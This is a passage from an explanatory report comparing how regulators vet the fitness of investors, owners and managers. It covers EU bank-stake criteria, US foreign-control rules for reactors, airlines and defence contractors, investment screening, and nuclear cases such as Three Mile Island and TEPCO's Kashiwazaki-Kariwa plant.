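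An assessor could also look for less obvious ties. The Anthropic trustees may own no shares, but two of the four run nonprofits. The founders plan to give away shares worth well over $100 billion at the listing price, and the company has put another $70 billion or so into a fund for public benefit. The assessor should ask whether any trustee's organisation has received or applied for some of this money. A bank supervisor would want to know about such a grant, even though it would not prove that the trustee had lost their independence.

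Promises about the future are much harder to verify. An assessor can read the founders' pledges and check whether they are legally binding, but can't tell whether a founder will keep one that isn't. Documents also can't show whether trustees would replace a chief executive who had just made the company a trillion dollars, or whether a supplier has hinted that deliveries might slow down. The best evidence would probably be a past decision in which safety cost the company or its leaders a lot of money, provided the assessor could see the internal estimates made at the time.

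## Checking major investors and foreign control

An investor who wants a large stake in a bank has to show a good record and legitimate funds. In nuclear power, aviation and defence, officials also ask whether the investor would bring the firm under foreign control. This second test doesn't measure honesty, competence or funding, so it can exclude an investor who has all three and pass a dishonest one of the right nationality.

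### Five criteria for buying into a bank

EU law gives supervisors five criteria for deciding whether someone may buy a large stake in a bank:

- the investor's reputation
- the reputation, knowledge and experience of anyone the investor would put in charge of the bank
- the investor's financial soundness
- the bank's ability to keep meeting its capital and other requirements, under an ownership structure that supervisors can oversee
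- any reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing.

A supervisor can refuse only on one of these grounds, or because the investor did not supply complete information. Thinking that the country already has enough banks is not a valid reason to refuse.

Financial soundness involves more for an investor than for a manager. A manager mainly has to avoid unpaid debts, but a major investor may have to put in more capital if the bank gets into trouble. Ownership structure can also count against an investor with a clean record. If someone holds a stake through twelve companies in six countries, the supervisor may not be able to work out who could rescue the bank or whom to hold to a promise.

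The European Central Bank's *Guide on qualifying holding procedures* calls for each case to be assessed individually and in proportion to the deal. A pension fund that wants a 10% stake as an investment has much less to explain than a buyer who wants control and must submit a business plan. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes draft guide on qualifying holding procedures*, the ECB decides these cases even for small banks that it does not supervise directly. In some countries, an investor who fails to notify the supervisor may lose the right to vote the shares until the purchase is approved.

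### Tracing the money

Supervisors want to know where the investor's money came from and how it reached the seller of the shares. Suppose an investor plans to pay €500 million for a stake and says the money came from selling a mining company. Supervisors can ask for the sale contract, the bank statements that show the buyer's payment, and the tax returns for that year. They would also want to know who bought the company. If the buyer was a shell company that paid three times the market price, the sale may have been a way to pass someone else's money to the investor.

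Suppose the investor has only €100 million and borrows the other €400 million at 8%, which costs €32 million a year in interest. If the bank pays €20 million a year in dividends on the stake, the investor is €12 million short every year and will probably press the bank to pay out money it needs to absorb losses. Even if the loan is legal, the supervisor can object on grounds of financial soundness. It should also find out what the lender gets if the investor defaults, which may be the shares.

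The EU has brought similar checks to newer businesses. Investors in companies that issue certain crypto tokens may have to produce evidence of the source of their funds, due diligence reports or legal opinions, according to Mondaq's *EBA publishes final report on draft RTS*.

A paper trail can show that €500 million came from the sale of a mine, but not whether the investor paid a bribe for the mining rights twenty years ago. The documents may also come from a country where the supervisor has no way to check them.

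### Sixty working days

The supervisor has 60 working days to assess a complete application. It can pause this period once to ask for more information, usually for up to 20 working days, or up to 30 if the investor is based outside the EU or is not a supervised firm. If it has not objected by the deadline, the law treats the purchase as approved.

As with British senior managers, however, the assessment period starts only when the application is complete. In a German case on the legal database Lexploria, the supervisor BaFin sent an investor questions on 27 January 2023. She answered by email on 1 February and by a letter that arrived on 3 February. On 21 February BaFin told her that the letter had completed her application and that the 60 days ran from 8 February to 5 May. On 3 April, about two-thirds of the way through that period, she met ECB representatives, including the chair of its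 supervisory board.

The deadline gives the supervisor about three months to investigate, compared with the six months to a year that Nevada often spends on a casino investor. Three months is enough to examine a listed insurance company with published accounts, but may not be enough for a private fortune spread over several countries. The supervisor can, however, refuse approval if the investor leaves important questions unanswered.

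### Silvio Berlusconi's stake in Banca Mediolanum

Refusals are rare, and one of the best known involved Silvio Berlusconi, a former Italian prime minister. He controlled Fininvest, a holding company that owned about 30% of the Italian financial group Mediolanum. In 2013 an Italian court convicted him of tax fraud. The next year the Bank of Italy gave Fininvest 30 months to sell most of its stake (Baldari, 2024), but another Italian court later overturned the order.

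Meanwhile, Mediolanum merged into its own subsidiary, Banca Mediolanum, so Fininvest now owned shares in the bank directly. The ECB treated this as a new acquisition and opposed it in October 2016. In *Fininvest and Berlusconi v ECB* (2022), the General Court of the European Union upheld the ECB's decision because Berlusconi's conviction meant that he did not satisfy the reputation criterion.

The EU's highest court disagreed in September 2024, after Berlusconi had died and his children had taken over the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2024) explains that he had only kept a stake he acquired before Italy adopted the relevant EU rules. The ECB therefore had no acquisition to oppose, but the court did not find that he had a good reputation.

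The ruling exposes a gap in any system that vets investors when they buy. Someone can pass the assessment honestly, keep the shares for ten years, and then commit fraud. Supervisors have other powers over existing owners, such as suspending their votes, but EU law ties these to influence that is likely to harm the management of the bank. If an owner is convicted of tax fraud elsewhere, it is harder for supervisors to show that likely harm than to refuse a new investor with the same conviction.

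### The ban on foreign-controlled reactors

A bank supervisor has no reason to refuse an investor just for being foreign, but for decades American nuclear law came close to requiring this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from licensing a reactor if it knows or has reason to believe that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates the applicant.

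Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1999 guidance, a foreign investor has control if it has the power to decide matters affecting the applicant's management or operations, even if it never uses that power. The guidance sets no general percentage threshold for control. An applicant with a foreign part-owner can submit a "negation action plan", a type of mitigation agreement that keeps Americans in charge of important decisions. The NRC's *Commission Case Law, Agency Case Histories, and FOCD Negation Action Plans* (2016) confirms that partial foreign ownership is acceptable if it does not lead to foreign control or domination. The guidance was much stricter about companies owned entirely by foreigners, and this determined the outcome for a reactor in Maryland.

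### Calvert Cliffs and South Texas

When UniStar applied to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs, the American company Constellation and the French company EDF each owned about half of UniStar. Four campaign groups objected in 2008 that the reactor would be under foreign control. They had a much stronger case after November 2010, when EDF bought Constellation's half of UniStar. The French government owned 85% of EDF.

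UniStar proposed giving a committee of American directors the exclusive right to decide matters that had to be under US control. NRC staff rejected the plan in April 2011, and the NRC's administrative judges agreed in *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, 2012). Nobody disputed that EDF owned the whole company, and the guidance made such an applicant ineligible unless Americans largely owned the foreign parent. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether EDF would misuse a reactor in Maryland or whether the committee could have stopped it.

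The judges gave UniStar 60 days to find an American partner. It didn't find one, and the five commissioners who head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to review the judges' decision. Their *Memorandum and Order*, from March 2013, says that UniStar's real complaint was about the NRC's policy, which the commissioners told their staff to reassess separately. UniStar withdrew its application in 2015.

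The US power company NRG Energy owned about 90% of Nuclear Innovation North America (NINA), the applicant for two new reactors in South Texas, and a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba owned the rest. But NRG had stopped investing after the Fukushima accident in 2011, leaving Toshiba to pay most of the bills. World Nuclear News' *NINA falls foul of foreign ownership law* reports that NRC staff told NINA in a letter of 29 April 2013 that it did not meet the foreign ownership requirements, because they thought Toshiba's financial support amounted to control or domination.

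This time the judges overruled the staff and decided for NINA on 10 April 2014 (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, *Order (Public Release of Partial Initial Decision)*, 2014). Burnell, an NRC spokesman, explains in *Untangling Foreign Involvement in New Reactors* (2014) that they relied on NINA's ownership structure and on other measures that would keep safety decisions under US control. He adds that the judges had little precedent on "control or domination" because earlier cases had mostly been about percentages of ownership in existing reactors.

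The NRC authorised the licences in February 2016, but Nuclear News' *Commissioners authorize new reactor licenses* (2016) reported that NINA was waiting for better market conditions before building. Toshiba withdrew in 2018, and the reactors were never built.

The South Texas decision is defensible, though it may seem odd to accept an applicant that depended on Japanese funding and refuse one whose owner ran dozens of reactors in France. A funder's power to stop a project is different from the power to decide how a reactor operates. The same reasoning might have helped EDF, whose American committee would also have made the sensitive decisions, but EDF was refused because it owned the whole applicant, which no committee could change.

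### What the ADVANCE Act changed

Congress relaxed the ban on foreign control of reactors in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) puts the change into the commission's rules. The ban no longer applies to owners from India and 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Turkey is also an OECD member but is excluded because its defence procurement agency was under certain US sanctions on the day the act became law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) confirmed that the rule would take effect on 7 July 2026.

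The exception applies only if the NRC finds that a licence would not endanger US defence and security or public health and safety. EDF could therefore apply for a reactor licence today without an American partner, but the NRC would have to consider whether EDF in particular is a dangerous owner, which it did not need to do in 2012.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the ban still covers plants that reprocess spent fuel or produce plutonium, and the rule does not settle what happens when some of the investors come from other countries. For example, the exception covers German companies, but if the largest shareholder of a company incorporated in Germany is a Chinese state fund, the NRC might decide that the fund controls the company, or reject the company on security grounds. Investors will have trouble predicting the outcome until the NRC updates its guidance or decides a case.

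### How Virgin America became American

US law also limits foreign control of airlines. US citizens must hold at least 75% of an airline's votes and make up at least two-thirds of its directors and managing officers, including the president. An airline that meets these thresholds must still be under the "actual control" of US citizens.

In December 2005, Virgin America applied to start flying. On paper it met the limits on foreign ownership, since an American investment vehicle called VAI held 75% of the votes, and Sir Richard Branson's British Virgin Group and two of its executives held the rest. Rival airlines and a pilots' union objected, and the Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006) proposed to refuse the application.

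The Department first examined who owned VAI. Most of VAI's money came through funds in the Cayman Islands or partnerships with at least one foreign partner. The Department normally treats each company in an ownership chain as either American or foreign, so one Canadian among a hundred partners can make a whole partnership foreign. It sometimes multiplies the ownership percentages along the chain instead, but only when the foreign investors are passive and have very small stakes. VAI's foreign investors met neither condition, so the Department counted VAI and its 75% stake as foreign.

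Virgin America would have had problems even with a different owner in VAI's place. The Virgin Group had created the airline, hired its managers and negotiated its aircraft leases. It was due to provide $88.4 million of the $177.3 million in funding, and its loans let it veto some decisions. The American investors bore little or no risk until the airline got its permit. The Department took this as a sign that their role was to make the company look American. A licence to use the Virgin name also restricted the airline's business decisions.

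The chief executive, Fred Reid, was an American and a former president of Delta Air Lines. Branson had appointed him in April 2004, more than a year before the American investors arrived. Reid was a problem because he appeared to owe his job to Branson, though nobody suggested that he was dishonest or unable to run an airline.

The company then offered to change nearly everything the Department had criticised. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007) lists the main changes:

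- a trustee would vote the Virgin Group's shares
- the Virgin Group would lose its vetoes and one of its three board seats
- a new chief executive with no previous ties to the foreign investors would replace Reid.

The Department also wanted the trustee to be required, in a conflict of interest, to vote the shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. It wanted the airline to be free to run flights under another name without paying royalties to the Virgin Group.

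Virgin America accepted all the conditions except the deadline for Reid to leave, and asked to keep him for at least another year. The Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2007) gave the airline six months to replace him and let him stay for up to three more months as a consultant. VAI had to wall off its foreign investors and then reapprove the airline's directors. The new chief executive, David Cush, came from American Airlines. PhocusWire's *Virgin America still a citizen and CEO Cush gets a board seat* reports that the Department later reviewed the airline's citizenship again and confirmed it.

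The outcome shows that an assessor can learn much more from contracts than from a list of shareholders. The vetoes were in the loan agreements and the restrictions were in the licence, so a check limited to the 75% rule might have missed both. But the rival airlines that pointed them out also wanted to keep a low-cost competitor out of the market. Removing Reid was also a severe step, given that the Department had already taken away Branson's vetoes and control over his shares, which limited how much Reid's gratitude could help him.

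### Defence contractors and their foreign owners

American defence contractors can't work with classified information until the government has cleared both the company and its key managers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of these clearances. The most senior manager, the chair of the board, and the officials responsible for security and insider threats always need a personal clearance. Other directors don't need one if the board formally excludes them from access to classified information.

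Investigators look into a manager's criminal record, debts, drug use, foreign relatives and business ties, and whether they answered the questions truthfully. Automated checks of official records then continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. The aim is to judge whether the manager can be trusted with secrets, so someone who has bankrupted two companies through poor judgement could pass, provided they paid their debts and told the truth. Yet a chief executive who can't get a clearance can't remain in charge of a company that depends on secret work, so the government effectively has a veto over the post.

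If the contractor has a foreign investor, DCSA also requires an agreement to mitigate foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* and the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* describe when each type of agreement applies. The table starts with the least restrictive type.

| Agreement | When it applies | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor has too few votes to choose a director | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified work |
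| Security control agreement | The investor can choose a director but does not control the company | Approved American directors balance the investor's |
| Special security agreement | The investor owns or controls the company | Approved American directors outnumber the investor's; access to the most sensitive secrets is limited |
| Proxy agreement | The investor owns or controls the company | Approved Americans vote the investor's shares |
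| Voting trust | The investor owns or controls the company | Approved American trustees hold the shares and vote them |

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) uses "mitigation" only for the first three. It calls the last two, the proxy agreement and the voting trust, "negation" because the owner gives up most ownership rights under them. The owner still receives the profits and usually keeps a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as selling the company.

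DCSA's example of the lightest case is a British investor with 10% of the votes and no right to a board seat. A foreign investor that owns the whole company can often choose between a special security agreement, which lets it keep some influence, and a proxy agreement, which gives the company easier access to secrets. The American arm of BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, has long had a special security agreement. According to a briefing from the industry association NDIA, companies with this type of agreement need a "national interest determination", an official finding that giving them the most sensitive information serves the country. Congress has since removed this requirement for many companies with owners from a few closely allied countries.

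The contractor must have a permanent government security committee on its board, except under a simple board resolution. ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work* explains that the company's security officer answers to this committee, whose chair must agree before the company appoints or replaces the officer. The outside directors, proxy holders and trustees sit on the committee. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* requires them to make sure the agency learns of any known attempt to break the agreement.

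A weakness of this arrangement is that it depends heavily on the outside directors' willingness to annoy the foreign owner, who normally proposes them. The company pays them, and a director who reports the owner for a small breach may not get another term. However, DCSA has to approve each director and also inspects the company, and directors who hide a breach risk losing their clearances.

On 7 May 2026 the government proposed a rule that would extend these agreements to unclassified defence contracts above $5 million. Many more companies would need advice, and possibly outside directors, so the compliance firms that welcome the proposal stand to gain from it.

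### Screening foreign investment in general

Most industries have no foreign-ownership rule of their own, and governments instead screen individual deals. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can examine any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to examine some smaller investments in companies with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can clear a deal, require a mitigation agreement, or ask the president to block it.

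CFIUS divides its analysis into three parts, according to presentation slides published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2015). "Threat" is the investor's intention and ability to do harm, which depends partly on its country. "Vulnerability" is what the business has that someone could exploit, and "consequence" is the damage that would result. A Chinese state company might score high on threat, but it would have far less trouble buying a chain of noodle restaurants, which has little to exploit, than a maker of military sensors.

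CFIUS has no fixed limit on foreign ownership, and according to the slides, even a stake of 10% or less can amount to control. The slides also cite an estimate that CFIUS reviewed only a tenth of the investments it could have reviewed and required mitigation in a tenth of those, or about 1% of eligible investments. These figures predate the 2018 expansion of CFIUS's authority.

Notifying CFIUS is voluntary for most deals but compulsory for some. Clearance generally protects an investor from a later challenge, which an investor risks by not notifying the committee. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr between 2016 and 2018 without notifying CFIUS. The committee later objected, reportedly because of the personal data the app held, and Kunlun sold Grindr in 2020.

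The British government screens deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Investors must get approval before they acquire more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including defence, civil nuclear power and artificial intelligence, and a purchase without approval is void. Ministers can also call in other deals for review up to five years after completion. The government has 30 working days for an initial review and can take another 75 for a full assessment, or longer if the investor agrees. The rules cover both British and foreign investors, which makes it harder to hide a foreign buyer behind a British one.

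British ministers have used the act against a purchase completed before it took effect. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, took full control of a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales, in July 2021. The act took effect in January 2022 but covers acquisitions made since November 2020. In November 2022, ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. The ECB lost the Berlusconi case because it could not find a new acquisition to oppose, but the British act expressly covered earlier ones. Under such a law, investors can lose a business they bought legally.

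### Clearing investors in advance

A foreign fund that buys ten American companies may have to answer the same questions about itself ten times. The Treasury therefore announced a Known Investor Program in May 2025, through which CFIUS would collect information about frequent investors before they file a deal. The Treasury asked for comments on its design on 9 February 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026). The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026) reports that a pilot was running by September and that an official expected the full programme to start early in 2027.

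The Treasury presented the Known Investor Program as a service for investors from allied countries. However, Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the proposed criteria do not formally limit the programme to particular countries. The criteria concern the investor's history with CFIUS and any ties to sanctioned parties or "adversary countries", such as China.

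Looking at an investor's ties makes more sense than looking at where it is registered. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* gives the example of a German drug company that wanted to buy another German company with operations in the US. CFIUS flagged the deal because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer, a tie that screening against a list of friendly countries would have missed.

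Advance clearance can only establish whether an investor is a threat, though. A fund that is harmless as the owner of a hotel chain might still be unsuitable for a company that holds soldiers' medical records, so CFIUS would have to assess vulnerability and consequence for every deal. The investor can also change after clearance. If a fund gets a new partner from an adversary country in March and buys a chipmaker in April, a file from the previous year is misleading. The programme will need to require investors to report such changes, much as banks must for their directors.

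### What the two approaches find and miss

The bank model and the foreign-control model often give opposite results for the same person. The table shows the likely outcomes for four hypothetical investors who each want 30% of a firm.

| Investor | Bank model | Foreign-control model |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen with a recent fraud conviction | Refusal | Approval |
| Honest fund owned by a friendly government | Approval | Approval with conditions, or refusal |
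| Citizen secretly investing a hostile government's money | Refusal, if the supervisor traces the money | Refusal, if officials look behind the name |
| Honest citizen who wants to cut safety spending | Approval, unless the plan endangers the bank's finances | Approval |

The two models could complement each other most when an investor is secret. Bank supervisors know how to trace money, and officials who screen for foreign control know how to check a loan or a licence for signs of influence. In Virgin America's case, both the money and the contracts pointed to the same person.

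Neither model is much help in identifying an investor who wants to cut safety spending, who may be a patriotic citizen with a clean record and plenty of money. A bank supervisor would read the business plan, but mainly to check whether the bank could still meet its obligations, and an official concerned with foreign control would have no reason to read it. Finding this investor requires someone who understands the firm's safety work well enough to see what the cuts would do.

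Nationality is a crude measure of loyalty, since most foreigners mean no harm and some citizens do. Officials still use it because a passport is much easier to check than a motive, and because a foreign government may be able to force even an honest owner to cooperate. The second reason is better, but it applies much less to a French power company or a British airline founder than to an investor from a country where companies cannot refuse the state's demands.

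The models also differ in what happens after approval. A defence contractor's security committee keeps meeting, its outside directors have to report breaches, and its managers' clearances remain under review. A bank supervisor also keeps watching the bank, but usually reassesses an investor in full only when their stake crosses another threshold. An investor who stays at 15% might therefore go twenty years without another full assessment.

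## How nuclear regulators judge people and companies

Nuclear regulators concentrate on the staff who work inside the plant and on the company as a whole, and seldom rule on whether a particular director is suitable. An American control-room operator needs a personal licence from the NRC, but the chief executive of the company that runs the reactor does not. In British banking, by contrast, the regulator must approve the chief executive but not the traders.

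The difference partly reflects how quickly things can go wrong. Banks usually fail because of decisions their leaders made over months or years, whereas at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, operators misunderstood their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted within hours. But leaders decide how much to spend on training and maintenance, so regulators still need some way to judge them, and they do it mostly by judging the company.

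### Examining operators

American reactor operators handle the controls, and senior operators direct them. Employers train both groups and nominate them for a licence. Candidates then take a written exam, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test. Part of the operating test takes place in a simulator of the plant's control room, where examiners stage emergencies such as a burst pipe.

An operator's licence lasts six years and normally covers only one plant. Operators train throughout that time and take an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. At Three Mile Island in 1981, they spent one week in six on training.

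The simulator lets examiners watch how candidates act under pressure, while a bank supervisor conducting an interview has to rely on candidates' own accounts of what they would do. But operators know when they are in a simulator, and a dishonest operator can pass as easily as an honest one.

### Screening everyone with access

The US has a separate system for checking the honesty and reliability of anyone who wants to enter the sensitive parts of a plant without an escort, including cleaners and contractors. Under NRC rules, the plant's operator confirms the person's identity, contacts past employers, looks at their credit history and asks people who know them about their character. The FBI searches for a criminal record. The person also takes drug and alcohol tests, which continue at random after they start work.

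Applicants also take a standard personality test. A psychologist or psychiatrist uses the results to assess whether they are trustworthy and reliable, and interviews some of them.

A personality test alone can't identify saboteurs, because they are so rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 workers would sabotage a reactor, and a test flags 80% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It would flag 8 saboteurs and about 5,000 harmless people, so only about one in 600 of those flagged would be dangerous. A worrying result is therefore a reasonable basis for an interview but not for automatic rejection.

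Screening continues after people get access. Colleagues and supervisors must report worrying behaviour, and the operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. Operators also share information about refusals, so a worker one plant has turned away can't simply apply to another. English hospitals had no such system when unfit directors moved between trusts.

However, a director who never enters the sensitive areas and has no electronic access to the plant's systems does not need this screening. The screening is better at protecting the reactor from sabotage by a disgruntled worker, such as a cleaner, than from a board that cuts the maintenance budget.

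### British licence conditions

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to nuclear site licences. Under condition 12, only "suitably qualified and experienced" people may do work that could affect safety. The company appoints the people who control and supervise this work, but the ONR can have any of them removed from that role if it considers them unfit.

Condition 36 requires the company to have enough money and staff to operate the site safely. Before making any change to its organisation that could affect safety, the company must assess that change. If a new owner wants to cut a maintenance team from 80 engineers to 60, for example, the company has to work out which tasks the remaining 60 could still do, and the ONR can stop the cut.

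This condition would help with the honest investor who wants to cut safety spending, because the ONR can judge the proposed cut without knowing the investor's motives. The condition works less well against a slow decline in which nobody proposes a change, such as when experienced engineers retire and their replacements know less.

### What "character" means in American nuclear law

The US has no direct equivalent of condition 36, but section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to consider a licence applicant's character. Congress did not define "character". In the NRC's *Decision* (1984) on Three Mile Island, an internal appeal board found no useful guidance on its meaning in the records of Congress and consulted a dictionary and a thesaurus.

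It could also draw on earlier cases. In 1980 the NRC's commissioners had written that a company could lose its licence for giving up responsibility for its plant or failing to keep informed about it. In another case, they treated merely planning to withhold important information as evidence of bad character.

In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission settled on a more practical definition of a company's character: its candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. Only behaviour connected with running a plant safely counts, and regulators should look at the whole pattern, including what the company did to correct its mistakes.

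The definition puts candour and truthfulness first because inspectors see only a small part of what happens in a plant. Suppose staff falsify one safety test in a hundred, and inspectors examine 50 tests chosen at random. The sample has only about a 40% chance of including a false test, and the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

### Cheating and false records at Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident destroyed Unit 2 at Three Mile Island. Unit 1 was already shut down for refuelling, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut until hearings had established whether its operator, Metropolitan Edison, could run it safely.

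The NRC told the judges to find out whether the company had enough staff and resources, whether the accident had revealed failings in its managers, and whether it could run one reactor while cleaning up the other. They also had to compare its record of breaking rules with the rest of the industry's. Stapleton (1985), a federal judge who later reviewed the case, recounts in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* that the NRC had expected 60 days of hearings but there were 155.

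Cheating was one reason for the delay. In April 1981, Unit 1's operators took new NRC exams in rooms that the NRC left unsupervised for long periods. A grader noticed that two shift supervisors had given some identical answers. Both admitted cheating and resigned. Kenneke (1982), in *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating*, reports that the judges found about 10% of the operators had cheated on NRC or company tests, but that senior managers had taken no part.

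Some of the evidence was hard to interpret. In one company quiz, three people who gave similar answers had all misspelled "challenge" as "challange". The judges concluded that two of them had cooperated but could not decide about the third.

The most senior person accused was Michael Ross, who managed operations at Unit 1. A former colleague reported hearing Ross say that he had kept the NRC's supervisor out of an exam room and persuaded the NRC to accept a wider range of answers. The official who heard the witnesses believed the accusation. The judges, who had the final say at that stage, did not, and Ross kept his job.

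In the other scandal, Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 operator, alleged that staff there had falsified tests of how much cooling water was leaking from the reactor. A reactor that leaks too much has to shut down for repairs. Federal prosecutors brought 11 charges covering October 1978 to the day of the accident, according to *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates* by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that opposed the restart. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one charge and no contest to six others.

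### Why the NRC allowed the restart

By then GPU Nuclear, a new company with the same parent, had taken over Unit 1. Eight of its 12 senior officers had joined the group after the accident. The training department had grown from seven people to 55, and three outside directors formed a safety committee. GPU Nuclear's president had moved to non-nuclear work. The prosecutor said there was no evidence that any of the new company's directors or officers had known about the false leak tests.

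In May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to let Unit 1 restart. They reasoned that they had to judge the people who would run the reactor now, and that most of the past misconduct was irrelevant because the old managers had left. As a safeguard, they had barred nearly everyone who operated Unit 2 before the accident from holding responsible jobs at Unit 1 without NRC approval.

The commissioners left one question about a senior leader open. Shortly after the accident, Herman Dieckamp, president of the parent company, had written to a congressman that there was no evidence anyone had recognised a sudden rise in pressure inside the reactor building at the time as a sign of core damage. The judges had not yet decided whether this was true. The commissioners went ahead because Dieckamp no longer had day-to-day responsibility for the reactor, although he was still on GPU Nuclear's board.

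James Asselstine, who cast the dissenting vote, objected that the NRC had treated each scandal separately and accepted the transfer of a few people as the solution. He thought the company had a pattern of denying problems until denial threatened to delay the restart, and that this had continued under GPU Nuclear. Although the company had just had an accident, NRC staff had told the commissioners that it was the most difficult to deal with over proving that electrical equipment would survive one.

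Frederick Bernthal, who voted for the restart but wanted more hearings, pointed out that the same management was running a reactor at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and that no commissioner had seriously tried to close it. If the company's character made it unfit to run one reactor, it was presumably unfit to run the other.

Asselstine had the better argument about the evidence. Replacing managers removes those who failed to stop the false tests, but it doesn't explain why the company had let such practices develop. However, it is difficult to see how GPU Nuclear could have satisfied him, because a company waiting for permission to restart a reactor can't show how it would behave without that pressure.

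Unit 1 restarted in October 1985 and ran until 2019 without a serious accident. That fits the majority's view but is weak evidence for it, since nearly every other American reactor has also avoided a serious accident.

### TEPCO's promises

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) faced a similar decision when TEPCO wanted to restart two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The NRA normally reviews a reactor's design and the operator's technical ability. But TEPCO had run Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011, so the NRA also considered whether the company was fit to run a nuclear plant.

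In 2017 the NRA questioned TEPCO's leaders and found the company fit, on condition that it write its promises into the plant's safety programme, which operators must follow by law. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, describes the result as seven basic principles. TEPCO's promises included finishing the clean-up of Fukushima, not putting profit ahead of safety, and making its president responsible for nuclear safety.

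A legally binding promise is better than one made in a speech by the president. But a promise not to put profit first is hard to enforce, because a company that delays a repair to save money will usually have another explanation. A promise to replace a particular security system by a certain date would be easier to check.

### The security failures and the 2021 order

In September 2020, an employee at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant took a colleague's ID card without permission and used it to enter the central control room. *東京電力柏崎刈羽原子力発電所における核物質防護に係る不適切事案について* (2021), a briefing by Japan's energy agency (資源エネルギー庁), reports that TEPCO later blamed weak management and a culture in which guards found it hard to be strict. Equipment for detecting intruders had also been failing since March 2020, and TEPCO had not put effective substitutes in place.

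The NRA's officials learned about the ID card the next day but did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. In the meantime, the commissioners approved the safety programme with TEPCO's seven promises.

The NRA gave the equipment failures its worst rating, red. In April 2021 it prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant or loading it into the reactors, as World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities* explains. The ban made it impossible to restart the reactors.

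TEPCO set up a committee of outsiders to examine the company's culture and the causes of the security failures. The committee interviewed 29 people, including the president, and surveyed about 4,000 nuclear staff, according to TEPCO's *IDカード不正使用および核物質防護設備の機能の一部喪失に関わる改善措置報告書概要* (2021). The NRA ran its own inspection, and its interim report, *東京電力柏崎刈羽原子力発電所におけるIDカード不正使用事案及び核物質防護設備の機能の一部喪失事案に対する追加検査の中間とりまとめ* (2022), listed TEPCO's general characteristics among the subjects to examine, along with any connection between the company's efficiency drive and the security failures.

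On 27 December 2023 the NRA lifted the order and confirmed that TEPCO was fit. JAIF reports that the NRA saw no reason to change its earlier finding. That test is easier to pass than a new assessment would have been, because when the evidence is balanced, a company keeps its existing status but would fail if it had to prove its fitness.

### TEPCO since 2023

One of the reactors, Unit 6, returned to commercial operation in April 2026, but the security problems have continued. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 lists several in *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (2026). An employee at headquarters copied secret security documents without following the rules and took them home. TEPCO then found other secret files in shared folders at its headquarters and three plants, and the NRA is still investigating.

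Screening depends on routine record-keeping as well as on psychologists and the FBI. In another case, an employee entered the protected area 15 times after their background check had expired. Someone had recorded the check as valid until July 2029 instead of October 2025, and no procedure required a second person to review the entry. Six other employees also had wrong dates on record, but none had entered the area.

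In February 2026, an operator used their own card to let out a colleague who had left theirs behind in the control room. The NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, considers this far less serious than the 2020 case, because both operators realised their mistake at once and reported it. He does not think the recent minor cases have a common cause. The government of Niigata, where the plant is, is less convinced, and in November it asked TEPCO to look for causes in the organisation.

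Yamanaka is right about the two operators, but the gate they used is more worrying, because it should have stopped the second person from leaving. Gates at the plant had been failing in this way since about 2016. TEPCO's lease and maintenance contract for the system ended in 2018, the manufacturer stopped repairing parts in 2020, and TEPCO made no definite plan to replace it. So the fault remained after an NRA inspection of the plant's security that took 4,268 person-hours. Either the inspectors missed it or nobody thought it important enough to fix.

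Unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa will restart more than a year late because TEPCO is behind schedule in building the reactor's anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

TEPCO's record might look worse than its competitors' partly because the NRA has examined it so closely. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* reports that the president and chair of Chubu Electric, another Japanese power company, resigned in 2026 after the company had manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors for years. The NRA had not specially examined Chubu's fitness because Chubu had not caused a nuclear disaster.

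### How to test a company's character

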